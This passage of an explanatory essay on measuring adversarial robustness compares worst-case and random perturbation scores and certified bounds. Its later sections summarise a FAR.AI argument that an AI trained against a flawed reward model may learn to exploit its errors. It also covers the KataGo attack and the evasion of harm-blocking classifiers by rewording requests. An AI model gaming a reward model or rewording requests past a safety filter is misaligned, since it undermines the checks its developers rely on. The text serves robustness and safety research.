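The argument for worst-case measures is that an attacker doesn't draw perturbations at random. A gradient search can take only a few steps to find a direction that noise would hit once in a billion tries. The argument for random measures is that a one-in-a-billion failure may be an acceptable risk if nobody is attacking. Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications only need the risk to stay below some threshold. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* applies this view by giving less weight to the most harmful examples during training. With its weight of exp(−c · loss) and c = 1, two attacked copies of an image with losses of 1 and 3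 would get 88% and 12% of the weight.

Mu and Lim object that a tolerated failure rate is another number somebody has to justify. A finite sample can't prove that the true failure rate is below the tolerated one, so the guarantee also needs a confidence level.

Whether attacks or random noise are the more important risk depends mostly on whether anyone has a reason to attack the system and the access to do it. A proof that D* is small would cover both risks within the same budget, since no random perturbation can move the prediction further than the worst-case one. The proof wouldn't cover larger noise, and ordinary camera noise can easily exceed an L2 budget of 36/255. A test with random noise can't establish how far an attack could move the prediction.

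### What the score leaves out

Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within a norm bound. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists attacks that use rotated images, stickers, changes to a single pixel and natural images chosen because the network misclassifies them. It also shows a typographic attack, in which words written in the picture fool an image classifier. A white 4-by-4-pixel sticker on a black part of a CIFAR-10 image is an L2 change of about 6.9, or 49 times the certified budget of 36/255. A person would notice the sticker but still recognize the object. The essay also cites evidence that defending against one kind of change can make a network more vulnerable to another.

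The inputs can change even without an attacker. An average R describes the images the evaluator tested, and robust accuracy has differed significantly between web images and the standard ImageNet test set. A scanner that scores well on last year's luggage may score badly on a new type of suitcase or after a camera replacement. The certificate for a Lipschitz network can be computed for each new image as it arrives, so it provides information that a test-set average can't, but it covers only the area around that image.

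D also doesn't measure how serious a mistake is, as the two shifts of 0.25 in the luggage example show. Someone has to work that out from how the system is used.

A stable prediction can also be wrong, and neither a high R nor a certificate rules that out. Brau and colleagues note that certifying a prediction as correct would require knowing the true answer when the classifier is used. Published evaluations can overlook this. Zhang and colleagues found that the code for the CVaR method had counted images they call "robustly wrong".

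### From classifiers to AI safety

The FAR.AI essay uses the fragility of classifiers and other systems to argue about much more capable AI. Most proposals for making such an AI pursue its developers' goals depend on helper systems that train or check the main one. For example, developers may train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the main system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training is a search for high-scoring answers, so if the reward model has errors that a search can find, the main system could learn to give answers that score well but that people wouldn't want.

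As evidence that such errors are likely, the essay notes that image classifiers remained vulnerable after almost a decade of intense research. It also cites an attack on the Go program KataGo. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. They chose Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since the point of the game is to withstand an opponent.

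The essay argues that an AI with the right goals could be exploitable without posing much of a threat, especially if it could repair itself, so the main concern is the helpers. The risk also depends on whether training rewards the main system for fooling them. The essay rates the risk high when the main system trains on a learned reward, and low to medium when it only imitates examples or when the helper is an auditing tool. It also concedes that more capable systems are often more robust, and that much of the fragility may come from incompetence that will disappear with time. It gives subjective estimates of a 20% chance that the problem is solved before AI transforms society, 45% that it is solved afterward, and 35% that it is never solved.

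A related argument treats adversarial examples as a small version of the AI safety problem. Developers use examples to teach a classifier what people see in a picture, and they hope to teach an AI what people want in the same way. The classifier agrees with people on almost every ordinary picture, but a search quickly finds pictures where it fails completely. On this view, researchers should solve the problem first in vision, where it is easier and has clear benchmarks.

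Both arguments support the claim that a model can behave well on average and still have failures that are easy to find by searching. This is a good reason to test reward models and other helpers by searching for failures as well as on ordinary examples. The arguments don't show that an AI has bad goals, or how likely it is to find and use a particular error.

Researchers also can't use an R measured on photographs to estimate how exploitable a reward model is, because the two settings differ too much. An attack on an image classifier usually has access to the network's weights and can change each pixel by at most 8/255. A system training against a reward model can change its answers without limit, which makes errors easier to reach, but it may have access only to the scores, which makes errors harder to find. To measure how exploitable the reward model is, researchers would have to search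 for answers that it scores highly and ask people whether those answers are good.

The score applies more directly to a classifier that blocks requests to an AI when their estimated probability of harm passes a threshold. D can measure how far rewording a request moves that probability, and the threshold arithmetic is the same as for the luggage scanner. But text has no standard counterpart to 8/255, so the evaluator would first have to decide which rewordings keep the request's meaning, and a high R would apply only to those.
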